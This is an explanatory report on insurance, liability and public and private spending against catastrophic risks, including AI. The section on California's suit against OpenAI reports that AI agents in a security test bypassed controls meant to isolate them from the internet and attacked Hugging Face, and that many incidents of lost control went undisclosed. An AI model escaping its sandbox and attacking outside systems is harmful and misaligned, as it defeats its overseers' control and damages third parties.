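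Insurers also inspect their customers and pay for research. In the 1970s, rising premiums led malpractice insurers and American anaesthetists to pool their records of past claims and look for safer practices. Doctors who adopted those practices got discounts of 15 to 25 percent. Deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients to 1 in 100,000 by the 1990s. Trout and colleagues describe such efforts as a major cause, though medicine was also improving in other ways.

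An insurer does not necessarily take into account harm to people it doesn't insure. Zeckhauser gives the example of a house built from flammable materials, which endangers its neighbours. A company that insured the whole street would charge the owner for that danger, but a rival could then sell the owner a cheaper policy that ignored it. Liability law can correct this by making the owner pay for the neighbours' losses, which the owner's insurer then has to cover.

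### The cost of a large enough reserve

Suppose a disaster has a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year and would cost $100 billion. The expected loss is $100 million a year. To be sure it can pay, an insurer needs $100 billion in reserve, and the investors who supply it could lose everything. If they want an extra return of 8 percent a year for taking that risk, the reserve costs $8 billion a year. The table compares this with 1,000 smaller, independent risks.

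| | One risk of $100 billion | 1,000 risks of $100 million each |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of each loss | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Total expected loss per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Reserve | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| Cost of the reserve per year | $8 billion | $80 million |
| Total premiums needed | $8.1 billion | $180 million |

For the smaller risks, a $1 billion reserve would cover ten losses in one year, and a year with more than ten would occur about once in 100 million years. The single large risk has the same expected loss but costs 45 times as much to insure. An insurer could reduce the cost by using one reserve to back several unrelated disasters. With ten disasters, the reserve would cost $800 million a year for each, still eight times the expected loss.

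A society could sensibly decide not to buy such expensive cover, so the lack of insurance is not evidence that prevention is underfunded. But without a premium, companies lose an incentive to reduce the risk. If the insurer could see that a company had halved the probability of a catastrophe, it could cut the premium by $50 million a year, which is the expected loss avoided. The rest of the premium would hardly change, because the insurer would need the same reserve.

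### Companies that cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof when it could cause more harm than it could pay for. If a company with $500 billion in assets caused $10 trillion of harm, it would bear at most 5 percent of the cost. If that harm had a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year, a precaution that halved the chance would be worth $5 billion a year to society but no more than $250 million a year to the company. Zeckhauser notes that a company will be too reckless if it pays less than the full cost of its accidents and too cautious if it pays more.

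According to Trout, studies of pollution have found strong evidence that companies spend too little on safety when they couldn't pay for all the harm an accident would cause, and that compulsory insurance can help. An insurer with enough money to pay the victims charges the company in advance for the full risk. In theory, a company close to bankruptcy may instead spend freely on safety, using money it would otherwise lose to its victims, but this effect matters little when an accident is unlikely.

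Trout had expected judgment-proofness, a company's inability to pay the damages it owes, to be the main reason AI companies take too little care, but he changed his mind. He asked which of them could survive a $20 billion claim, about the most that insurers could cover. In 2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars and could easily have paid, though several start-ups probably could not have. He also doubted that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. He gave more weight to the race for customers, the ease with which rivals can copy safety research, and founders' overconfidence.

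The $20 billion test shows how much private insurance could do about the problem, but not that the problem is small. Even the richest of these companies could not pay the damages from a $10 trillion loss.

Insurance and liability can't work for human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or sue. Zeckhauser similarly argued that neither would have worked for nuclear war. A company's leaders would also die in an extinction, so they have a strong reason to be careful, but that reason reflects the value of their own lives and not those of 8 billion other people.

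One way around this is to charge companies before a catastrophe happens. Trout and colleagues report that the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed extra damages for accidents that are near misses, so that the company also pays for the catastrophe it risked. This can work only if smaller accidents come first and reveal the danger.

### Nuclear power and terrorism

Governments have intervened where private insurance was missing. American utilities largely refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The Act required operators to carry insurance, clarified who was liable and committed the government to helping cover the largest losses. Insurers pooled their money to provide the required insurance.

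Trout and colleagues describe three layers of coverage for nuclear accidents. Private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million of damage. The operators of all the reactors cover about the next $13 billion, which they split equally per reactor and pay only after an accident. The government is responsible for anything beyond that. After adjusting for inflation, the insurers' maximum has hardly risen since 1957.

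Before the September 11 attacks, American insurers usually covered terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks caused about $80 billion in damage, of which $32.5 billion was insured. Insurers then excluded terrorism or raised their prices sharply. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the price per dollar of coverage rose more than 275-fold, according to Trout. Construction projects stopped because their loans required insurance that owners could no longer buy.

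Congress created a federal programme in 2002 to bring insurers back to terrorism insurance. Under the 2019 law that renewed it to the end of 2027, federal payments begin only if an attack causes more than $200 million in insured losses. Each insurer first pays claims equal to 20 percent of its premiums from the previous year. The government then pays 80 percent of the rest, and neither has to pay for losses above $100 billion in a year. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $1.2 billion in claims would pay $400 million, and the government would pay $800 million.

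Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection, although the government can later recover some of its payouts through surcharges on policies. Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has caused moral hazard, meaning that people take less care because someone else will pay. Price-Anderson, by contrast, has earned the government a modest net income.

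### Whether limited liability makes nuclear plants less safe

The argument against the limit on nuclear liability is that it gives operators too little reason to prevent the worst accidents, as limited assets do for judgment-proof companies. If an accident cost $100 billion, insurers and the industry would pay $13.5 billion. The operator at fault would pay only the same share of the industry's contribution as every other operator, a small fraction of the total.

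But a company can't pay more than it owns, so removing the limit would change incentives only for operators that could pay more than the limit. Trout adds that beyond a certain level of damages, raising the limit probably does little to make companies more careful.

Defenders of nuclear insurance point out that the insurers' pool employs nuclear engineers, who inspect each plant and add a surcharge if they find problems. Their ratings agree fairly well with the federal regulator's reports and with a safety index that the industry normally keeps private. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, operators also set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. A mutual insurer, owned by its customers, supported the institute by offering discounts for good results. Serious incidents then declined sharply.

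This record shows that insurers can recognise a safer plant, but it is weaker evidence that they made plants safer, because federal regulators also tightened their rules after Three Mile Island. It also does not settle the argument over the liability limit. The operators acted because they had discovered how much they could lose from damage to their own plants, and the law does not limit those losses. An AI company might lose far less of its own property in a disaster that killed many people outside the company.

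### What AI companies' insurance covers

AI developers mostly rely on policies that insurers wrote with other risks in mind. Trout lists three kinds:

- Professional cover for technology companies may pay if an AI agent gives a customer wrong information or makes an unauthorised transaction.
- General liability insurance may pay if AI in a physical product injures someone or damages property.
- Some cyber policies may pay if a badly built agent makes a data breach worse.

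Few of these policies mention AI. Insurers call this "silent" cover because the policy neither explicitly includes nor excludes harm from AI. Courts tend to favour the customer when the wording is unclear. Trout and colleagues report that, in March 2026, such policies accounted for more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents.

American consumers filed about 800 lawsuits over AI in 2025, 140 percent more than the year before, and many insurers responded by excluding AI from their policies. Late in 2025, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, was preparing wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Some insurers now sell policies that explicitly cover AI, but Trout and colleagues describe these as early and inconsistent.

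The new exclusions mainly affect everyday losses, because catastrophes already had little cover. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit the payment for any single claim. The largest technology companies can insure themselves through a "captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent. A captive can help a company manage its money, but no outsider questions the company's view of the danger.

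### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July cyberattack by its AI agents. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over roughly two and a half days. The attack reached five customer datasets. OpenAI had acknowledged in August that models in a security test had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet.

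The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices and of creating a public nuisance, the legal term for interfering with rights that a community shares. It is asking the court to order changes to the company's conduct, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants. The total would depend on how the court counted violations. At 80 violations each, the defendants would owe $400,000 together, and at a million each they would owe $5 billion.

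In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. The spokesperson added that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the incident.

The July attack did little damage compared with what California fears from more capable systems. If the state wins, companies will have more reason to expect legal consequences from a near miss, while there is still someone to sue. But liability can also discourage openness. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that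 the state also accuses the company of refusing to provide full information about them. A company that expects each disclosure to become evidence against it may record fewer problems. Trout and colleagues therefore want governments to change liability and disclosure rules so that companies gain more from learning from incidents than from hiding them.

### Making AI developers buy insurance

Trout, who works for a firm that insures AI risks, thinks governments should require the leading developers to insure against catastrophes. Overconfident companies buy too little insurance, and judgment-proof ones have no reason to insure against claims they could never pay.

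| | Weak requirement | Trout's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few developers of the most advanced models |
| What it covers | Many kinds of harm, mostly small | Specific catastrophes, such as infrastructure failure or biological attacks |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions for catastrophes | Allowed | Not allowed |
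| Who may provide it | Almost any insurer, including a company's own captive | Only financially strong insurers, and no captive that covers just one company |

Insurers told him they might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of such cover, for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 percent of the maximum payment. Ordinary cyber insurance usually costs less than 0.5 percent. The cost of holding a reserve could account for most of the high price, as in the $100 billion example, so the price does not mean that insurers expect a catastrophe every ten or fifteen years. He expects insurers to refuse cover much above $500 million.

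He would prefer the AI companies to form a mutual insurer, as nuclear operators did. Its members would share the cost of accidents, so each would have a reason to check the others' safety and to pay for research that all of them could use. If they failed to agree, the government could force insurers to form a joint pool, which would charge more and probably do less to prevent losses.

A mutual insurer would be better at inspection than at spreading risk. A handful of companies that build similar systems may face the same dangers at the same time, and a disaster that ruined confidence in AI would make every member poorer just when the mutual needed their money. Members might also prefer low premiums to accurate ones. Trout would therefore require the insurer to have a high financial strength rating.

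Catastrophe bonds could bring in money from other investors, who put it in a trust and earn high interest but lose some or all of it if a specified disaster happens. The trust is a full reserve, so the bonds do not avoid the cost of holding one. Catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of cyber insurance. Their prices might show how dangerous investors think AI is, but Trout and colleagues doubt that investors know enough about AI companies to judge the danger without costly outside assessments. For the largest losses, they favour a government layer like the one in nuclear insurance, possibly in return for premiums and safety requirements. The same AI insurance firm led their report, and its co-authors include people from insurers and AI companies, some of which would gain from a larger market.

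The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff object that insurers will struggle to tell a careful AI company from a careless one, as they have in cyber insurance. Trout accepts that this is a serious problem, but replies that insurers could refuse cover to companies without certain safeguards, and that even a crude premium based on a company's size would discourage it from expanding dangerous work too quickly. Such a premium would not, however, reward a company for making that work safer.

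Insurers can also cut their costs by helping customers avoid blame. Some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who kept damaging findings hidden. Where courts judge a company's conduct against normal industry practice, a single insurer for the whole industry might even prefer to keep standards low. Trout proposes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. The company then has less to gain from hiding carelessness, although it can still dispute whether it caused the harm.

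Even the stronger requirement, a $2 billion policy, would cover only 0.02 percent of a worst-case loss of $10 trillion. For disasters of that size, any improvement would have to come mainly from the insurer's inspections and policy conditions.

Lawmakers might also treat compulsory insurance as a substitute for regulation and never build their own expertise. Trout points out that insurance and regulation can support each other. American car insurers, for example, lobbied the government to make airbags compulsory. But those insurers were already paying for crashes every day, whereas an AI insurer might have no catastrophe to learn from until it was too late.

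## Spending on other catastrophic hazards

Voters, regulators and courts, like insurers, have no experience of an AI catastrophe. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener argued that societies neglect rare disasters mainly because they lack experience of them. If he is right, hazards that nobody has lived through should attract little money. Comparing spending on several hazards is one way to test both this prediction and the broader claim that societies systematically underfund the prevention of catastrophes.

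### The tragedy of the uncommons

In the familiar "tragedy of the commons", people who share a resource, such as a fishery, each take too much of it. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, argues that societies can learn from experience to cooperate against this kind of harm. Rare catastrophes offer no such lessons, and he gives three reasons why people neglect them:

- **Unavailability.** People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can recall examples, and nobody can recall a disaster that has never happened.
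- **Mass numbing.** Concern does not keep pace with the number of deaths.
- **Underdeterrence.** The threat of a lawsuit or a fine has little force if the disaster would destroy the company that should pay, or the courts themselves.

Wiener thinks the better argument for precaution is that people cannot learn from a catastrophe in time to prevent it, although many arguments start from scientific uncertainty. He also expects experts to worry more than the public about such catastrophes, whereas the public often worries more than experts about dangers it has experienced.

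His theory does not imply that every frightening scenario deserves money. Wiener (2005, *Book Reviews*) had already written of a "tragedy of the uncommons" in a review of Posner's *Catastrophe*. He pointed out there that the number of imaginable disasters grows without limit as one considers lower probabilities. Prevention can also create new dangers. Trying to deflect an asteroid, for example, might break it into several pieces that are more likely to hit the Earth. He also noted that dread can make people exaggerate rare risks.

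### Four hazards compared

Nobody publishes comparable loss estimates for different catastrophes, so the ones here are rough calculations. They cover losses to Americans only and value each life at $7 million unless stated otherwise.

The US National Research Council estimated in 2010 that asteroid impacts would kill 91 people a year worldwide, averaged over a very long period. About four of them would be American, a loss of roughly $30 million a year. Posner's figures implied a much larger loss, partly because he wrote before astronomers had found most of the biggest asteroids and ruled out a collision with them in the near future.

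Ord's estimate of the risk from engineered pandemics, which rests only on judgment, is 3 percent a century, or about 0.03 percent a year. If such a pandemic killed five in nine Americans, the expected loss would be about 55,000 lives, or $385 billion, a year.

The world's commercial nuclear reactors have operated for a combined 20,000 years or so, with two accidents that released large amounts of radioactive material, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, the roughly 95 American reactors would have such an accident about once a century. In 2023, Japan's government put the cost of Fukushima at 23.4 trillion yen, or about $160 billion. For the American reactors, that implies an expected loss of $1.5 billion a year.

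Islamist terrorists killed about seven people a year in the United States between the September 11 attacks and 2016, according to the Cato Institute's *Countering Terrorism in the United States* (2017). At $15 million per life, a value recommended for homeland security, those deaths represent a loss of about $100 million a year. An attack like September 11, which cost about $200 billion, would add an average of $10 billion a year if it happened every twenty years.

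The Stimson Center's *First Full Accounting of US Counterterrorism Finds US has Spent $2.8 Trillion* (2018) gives the widest measure of counterterrorism spending, covering 2002 to 2017. The table uses domestic spending because 60 percent of that total went to emergency and overseas military operations, according to The Fiscal Times' *What the War on Terror Has Cost Since 9/11* (2018). A current figure is hard to find because the White House budget office stopped its yearly report on homeland security spending, as *US spends less on Philippines despite being allies* (2018) notes. The asteroid figure comes from NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025).

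| Hazard | Yearly US spending | Expected US loss per year | Uncertainty in the loss | Trend in spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | $297 million (NASA, fiscal 2024) | $30 million | Several-fold, with no recorded mass deaths to check it against | About 80 times the 2009 level, but due to fall in 2028 |
| Engineered pandemics | About $3 billion for all biosecurity (Shulman and Thornley, 2019 figure) | $385 billion | A hundredfold or more | Rises after outbreaks, then fades |
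| Nuclear power accidents | About $940 million for the federal regulator (its 2025 budget); operators' costs are extra | $1.5 billion | $0.2 to $5 billion from the small number of accidents alone | The regulator's budget is below its 2014 level |
| Terrorism | $72 billion within the country (Cato Institute, 2016) | $0.1 to $10 billion | A hundredfold, and more if terrorists could get a nuclear bomb | All counterterrorism fell from $260 billion in 2008 to $175 billion in 2017 (Stimson Center) |

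International spending on controlling biological weapons is far smaller. Ord noted in 2020 that the staff of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans them, had a yearly budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. In 2022 the member states agreed to expand the staff from three people to four. The convention has no system for verifying that members comply, so a larger staff alone might achieve little.

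Spending relative to expected loss varies widely between hazards. The United States spends less than a cent on biosecurity for each dollar of expected loss from engineered pandemics, and at least $7 on domestic counterterrorism for each dollar of expected loss from terrorism. Like Posner's ratios, these do not measure what the next dollar would achieve. The expected losses also already reflect existing protection, so a small loss may mean that past spending worked.

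### Nuclear safety rules

Most spending on nuclear safety doesn't appear in government budgets because plant operators pay for containment buildings, backup cooling and guards, and their customers pay through electricity prices. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in 1990 that stricter regulation had quadrupled the cost of building an American plant between the early 1970s and the early 1980s, after adjusting for inflation. He estimated that the added safety cost about $2.5 billion for each life saved, more than 170 times the value of life that the Department of Transportation uses today.

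Defenders of the rules can reply that plants have few accidents because of them. The cost per life saved also depends on how many people the older plants would have killed. Insurers' premiums in 1981 implied a danger 50 times the official estimate. If the rules saved 50 times as many lives as Cohen thought, each life saved would have cost $50 million, which is much more reasonable but still several times what US agencies normally accept.

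A better reply is that deaths are a small part of the loss from a nuclear accident. Japan has officially attributed one death to radiation from Fukushima, but the accident forced mass evacuations and cost about $160 billion. Suppose a rule removed a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of such an accident at one plant for forty years. It would avoid $640 million of expected loss before discounting, but if it saved no lives, it would be worthless by Cohen's measure.

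Expensive safety rules can also cause deaths elsewhere, the kind of trade-off Wiener warned about. Coal smoke kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, so a nuclear safety rule that leads a utility to burn coal instead may do more harm than good.

The argument that too much is spent on nuclear safety is weaker for recent rules. Since the 1980s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has generally had to show that an upgrade to existing plants is worth its cost before requiring it, unless the plants need it to be adequately safe. In 2015 it declined to require filters on the emergency vents of reactors like those at Fukushima, because its staff had found that the extra safety would not justify the expense.

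### Homeland security after 2001

By 2010 the United States was spending about $75 billion a year more on domestic counterterrorism than before the September 11 attacks, when it had spent about $25 billion. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, asked how many attacks this increase would have to prevent to be worthwhile. The number of attacks a year that would have to be on the way, if nothing were done to stop them, is

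N = C / (r × L)

where C is the yearly cost of the measures, r is the share of the risk they remove, and L is the loss from one attack. The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart assumed that older measures and a more alert public already removed 45 percent of the risk, and that the new spending removed another 50 percent. They considered this generous to the new spending, because governments usually adopt the most cost-effective measures first.

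| Type of attack | Loss per attack | Attacks needed to justify $75 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Marathon bombing | $500 million | 300 a year |
| London bombings of 2005 | $5 billion | 30 a year |
| September 11 | $200 billion | 3 every four years |
| Nuclear bomb at a major port | $1 trillion | 1 every seven years |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station, New York | $5 trillion | 1 every 33 years |

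In the twelve years after September 11, 54 cases came to light in which Islamist terrorists planned or carried out violence in the United States. The attacks killed 19 people. If all 54 plots had succeeded and each had done as much damage as the Boston Marathon bombing, losses would have averaged about $2.3 billion a year, or about 3 percent of $75 billion.

Mueller and Stewart doubt that security measures deterred many other attacks. They argue that a determined terrorist who could not attack a military base could find an easier target, and that few plots appeared even in the months before most of the new measures were working. They also doubt that agencies foiled many large plots in secret. The journalist Dana Priest asked officials for examples, even in general terms, and received none.

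Clark Kent Ervin, a former inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, defended continued vigilance in *I'd Rather Err on the Side of the Believers* (Cato Unbound, 2006). He argued that ports, trains, chemical plants and shopping centres were almost as vulnerable as they had been five years earlier, and that terrorists need to succeed only once. If he was right about the targets, better protection cannot explain why attacks were so rare, though intelligence work still could.

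The best argument for the spending is that it could prevent the attacks in the bottom rows of the table. If terrorists had a 3 percent chance each year of destroying central New York with a nuclear bomb, and the new measures halved it, the spending would pay for itself. Mueller and Stewart think such an attack is very unlikely, but its probability is hard to estimate from the record of small plots. Even so, much of the money went to measures that would not stop a nuclear bomb, such as body scanners for airline passengers.

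Another argument is that preventing an attack might also prevent a war. The wars after September 11 cost far more than the attacks, so even a small chance of avoiding another war would be valuable. Mueller and Stewart answer that the United States paid for both the wars and domestic security.

They criticise some measures more than others, and consider hardened cockpit doors cost-effective. The FBI's $3 billion for counterterrorism would be worthwhile if an attack like September 11 would otherwise happen once every 60 years and the spending removed 90 percent of that risk. Air marshals and body scanners together cost nearly as much as the FBI's programme but seemed to add almost no safety. Counterterrorism as a whole could therefore be overfunded even if some parts of it deserved more money.

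The department's methods made such mistakes likely. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (Mueller and Stewart, 2011) describes a scoring system that gave each possible target up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and up to 20 for the likelihood of one. Officials added these scores instead of multiplying probability by loss. A target that nobody would ever attack could therefore outrank one that terrorists were certain to attack, by 80 points to 50.

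### How spending on asteroid defence grew

For years governments spent almost nothing on asteroid defence. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but provided no money for the search. Dreier (2019), in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*, reports that at the time, the search received less than NASA headquarters spent on employee travel.

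| Fiscal year | NASA spending on asteroid defence |
|---|---|
| 2009 | $3.7 million |
| 2012 | $20.4 million |
| 2014 | $40.5 million |
| 2019 | $157 million |
| 2024 | $297 million |
| 2026 (requested) | $304 million |
| 2028 (projected) | $81 million |

The search for asteroids had several political advantages: scientists could estimate the odds of an impact, one agency was clearly responsible, the search cost a tiny part of that agency's budget, and no industry stood to lose from it. These advantages already existed in 2005, so they cannot explain why spending began to rise in 2010.

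Dreier found that NASA's plans for astronauts were a more immediate cause. The agency asked for about $20 million for 2011, when it was considering sending people to an asteroid, and $40 million for 2014, when it wanted to move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to explore. It cited these plans as reasons to search for more asteroids. A National Research Council report in 2010 also strengthened the scientific case. The meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in February 2013 injured more than 1,000 people, but it probably did not cause the 2014 increase, because the White House had already settled its request.

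Congress later began funding an asteroid deflection test before NASA had formally proposed it. Dreier suspects that legislators wanted work for the Maryland laboratory that managed the mission, which had no other planetary missions on the way. In 2022 the mission's spacecraft hit an asteroid and changed its orbit.

Asteroid detection is still somewhat neglected. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) estimates that NASA had found 45 percent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by April 2025. Congress had wanted 90 percent by 2020. The office in charge had one full-time civil servant. Most of its budget goes to NEO Surveyor, a $1.6 billion space telescope that NASA plans to launch by 2028. Congress gave the telescope $300 million for 2026, more than the $266 million the White House had requested, according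 to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*.

Spending will fall once NASA has built the telescope, so the drop in 2028 is not in itself a sign of neglect. The NASA Office of Inspector General was more concerned that NASA lacked a detailed plan for what would follow. The Arizona Daily Star reports that the White House has also twice proposed ending a mission to study Apophis, an asteroid that will pass within 20,000 miles of Earth in 2029.

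Asteroid defence may no longer be underfunded if only the benefits to Americans count. If the telescope and later deflection missions removed half the danger, they would save Americans about $15 million a year, and the telescope alone would take more than a century to pay for itself. If every life in the world were valued equally, it would take about five years. The United States is paying for a global public good that mostly benefits other countries, which we would not expect from free-riding alone.

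### Which hazards attract money

Wiener's theory fits terrorism and nuclear power, where spending rose after disasters that people remember. It also fits engineered pandemics, which nobody has experienced. But a remembered disaster does not always lead to sustained spending. Covid-19 killed more than a million Americans without producing lasting budgets for prevention. Spending can also rise without such a disaster, as it did eightyfold for asteroids, although no impact in modern times has killed many people.

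Spending also seems to grow when it serves an organisation's other aims. Counterterrorism money went to more than thirty federal agencies, and asteroid searches helped NASA plan missions for astronauts. The staff of the Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, have few contracts or jobs to offer. Spending can also grow without money from legislators, as in nuclear safety, where a regulator can make companies pay even when they object.

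Four hazards are too few to show which features cause high or low spending, though they are enough to disprove the claim that societies always spend too little on rare disasters. The hazards differ in whether they have a memorable disaster, a responsible agency, measurable odds and organised supporters, and in who pays for prevention, so several explanations fit equally well. All the budgets compared are American, and researchers write about these hazards partly because their budgets are unusual. Dreier's history of asteroid spending is somewhat better evidence about causes, because it follows one hazard over a period when the danger and the arguments for prevention stayed much the same.

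## What is spent on AI safety

Philanthropists, governments and AI companies all pay for AI safety, and they define it differently. No single budget covers this spending, whereas NASA's spending on asteroid defence appears in its own budget. Companies may well spend the most on AI safety, but they publish little about it, so any overall total is partly guesswork.

### Philanthropy

The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It made about $400 million in AI safety grants in 2025 and will probably make about $1 billion in 2026. The table gives rough figures for the main funders, based on public grant lists, announcements and job advertisements.

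| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | For 2025, public grants from two funds; unpublished grants are extra |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Mostly money that donors gave on its advice |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | An estimated share of its giving to all causes |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | For 2026, its planned giving, which may include other causes |
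| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Grants funded by the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn |
| Six smaller funders | $29 million | $50 million | For 2026, only the four with estimates |
| Total | $554 million | $1.78 billion | |

If the forecasts are right, the total will have more than tripled in a year. Coefficient Giving accounts for about half of the increase, and Longview and the OpenAI Foundation for most of the rest.

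Some of the forecasts are shaky. Longview's website listed a running total of $89 million at the end of 2025 and $266 million in June 2026. Doubling the increase gives a forecast of about $350 million for 2026, which will be too high if a few large gifts arrived in the spring.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to give $1 billion across all its causes in 2026 and had announced $130 million in grants by midyear. Its programme on "AI resilience" covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, as well as the safety of AI models. Much of the $250 million could therefore go to work that other funders would not call AI safety.

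A little of the money is counted twice in the table. For instance, Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, which makes small grants of its own. Even if everything that BlueDot and two similar organisations, Manifund and Lightcone Commons, hand out in 2026 came from other funders in the table, removing the double counting would lower the total by only $30 million, or less than 2 percent.

The critic Nirit Weiss-Blatt has published a map of AI safety funding that totals $2.9 billion. The total combines money already given with projected giving, so it is not an annual figure. Adding the 2025 and 2026 columns of the table would create a similar problem, because funders have not given the resulting $2.3 billion in either year.

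### Governments

The Alignment Project is the largest AI safety research programme for which Britain has published figures. The country's AI Security Institute runs it to fund research on making AI act as people intend. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts the programme's funding at more than £27 million, or about $36 million. The programme supports 60 projects in eight countries, with a second round of grants to follow, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026).

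About a fifth of that money, £5.6 million, comes from OpenAI, so a total that included both the whole project and OpenAI's own safety spending would count it twice.

In March 2025 the UK government also opened a £5 million fund for research on AI security, including the misuse of AI and the protection of critical systems. Both programmes provide one-off sums that researchers will spend over several years. Even if they spent all the money in 2026, it would add less than 3 percent to the philanthropic total.

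Broader research budgets are much larger, but perhaps little of the money concerns catastrophic risks. UKRI, Britain's main public funder of research, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, or £400 million a year. Its priorities include explainable AI, which aims to show why a system gave a particular answer. Such research could help detect a dangerous model, or help a bank explain why it refused a loan. Some of this work belongs in a count of safety spending, but including the whole £400 million would roughly double the 2025 philanthropic total.

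These grants exclude the cost of running the agencies that test AI models, such as the AI Security Institute itself, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the European Union's AI Office. Governments therefore spend at least this much on AI safety.

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, describes all three agencies as small teams that depend on outside experts for even their basic duties. Those duties are growing. In August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce rules on the most advanced models, and a June executive order directed the US government to test such models for hacking ability before release.

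Donors are paying for some of the work that regulators need. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) lists $700,000 for two groups developing tests of whether AI models manipulate people. The AI Office needed the tests to enforce its rules but lacked the capacity to produce them. When spending is grouped by payer, this money counts as philanthropy, although it funds part of a regulator's job.

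### Companies

The most useful company figure comes from Anthropic. It estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its computing power for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Because the estimate covers only one week, a large training run starting or finishing that week could have changed the percentage without any change in the safety work.

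Anthropic warned against treating the percentage as a measure of its total safety effort. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, explains that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training an advanced model. A company could have a fifth of its researchers working on safety and still spend only 6 percent of its research compute on it.

Anthropic's 6 percent is lower than the share in Gan's models of AI development, where safety gets about 9 percent of research compute. If Anthropic's figure is typical and measures the same thing, those models start with too much safety research.

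Anthropic has not given a dollar figure for the 6 percent, but its finances allow a rough guess. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) reports revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent, which implies costs of about $15 billion. If a third of that paid for research compute, the 6 percent used for safety would cost about $300 million a quarter, or $1.2 billion a year, which is more than Coefficient Giving expects to give in 2026.

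The one-third figure is an assumption, and halving it would halve the result. But the calculation suggests that a total counting only philanthropic and government spending could miss most of the money spent on AI safety.

Investors might eventually learn more from the companies' legal filings. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public, describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people affected by its conduct and the goal of developing AI responsibly. This gives the company legal room to spend more on safety than profit alone would justify, but the requirement does not set an amount. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, thinks the filing plays down how much Anthropic is willing to sacrifice for safety.

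OpenAI made the best-known pledge of compute for AI safety. In July 2023 it said that over the next four years it would use 20 percent of the compute it had already secured to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It disbanded the team leading that work in May 2024, so the pledge is poor evidence of how much compute the company went on to use for safety.

The pledge would also have shrunk as a share of OpenAI's compute, because it applied to what the company had secured by 2023, and AI companies have expanded enormously since. If a company's compute grows eightfold, 20 percent of the original amount is 2.5 percent of the new one. Gan notes that researchers led by Yoshua Bengio made a more demanding proposal in 2024, calling for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, so that this spending would rise with the budgets.

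There is no industry-wide total for AI safety spending. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that the public cannot see what happens inside AI companies. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so that they can check figures like the 6 percent.

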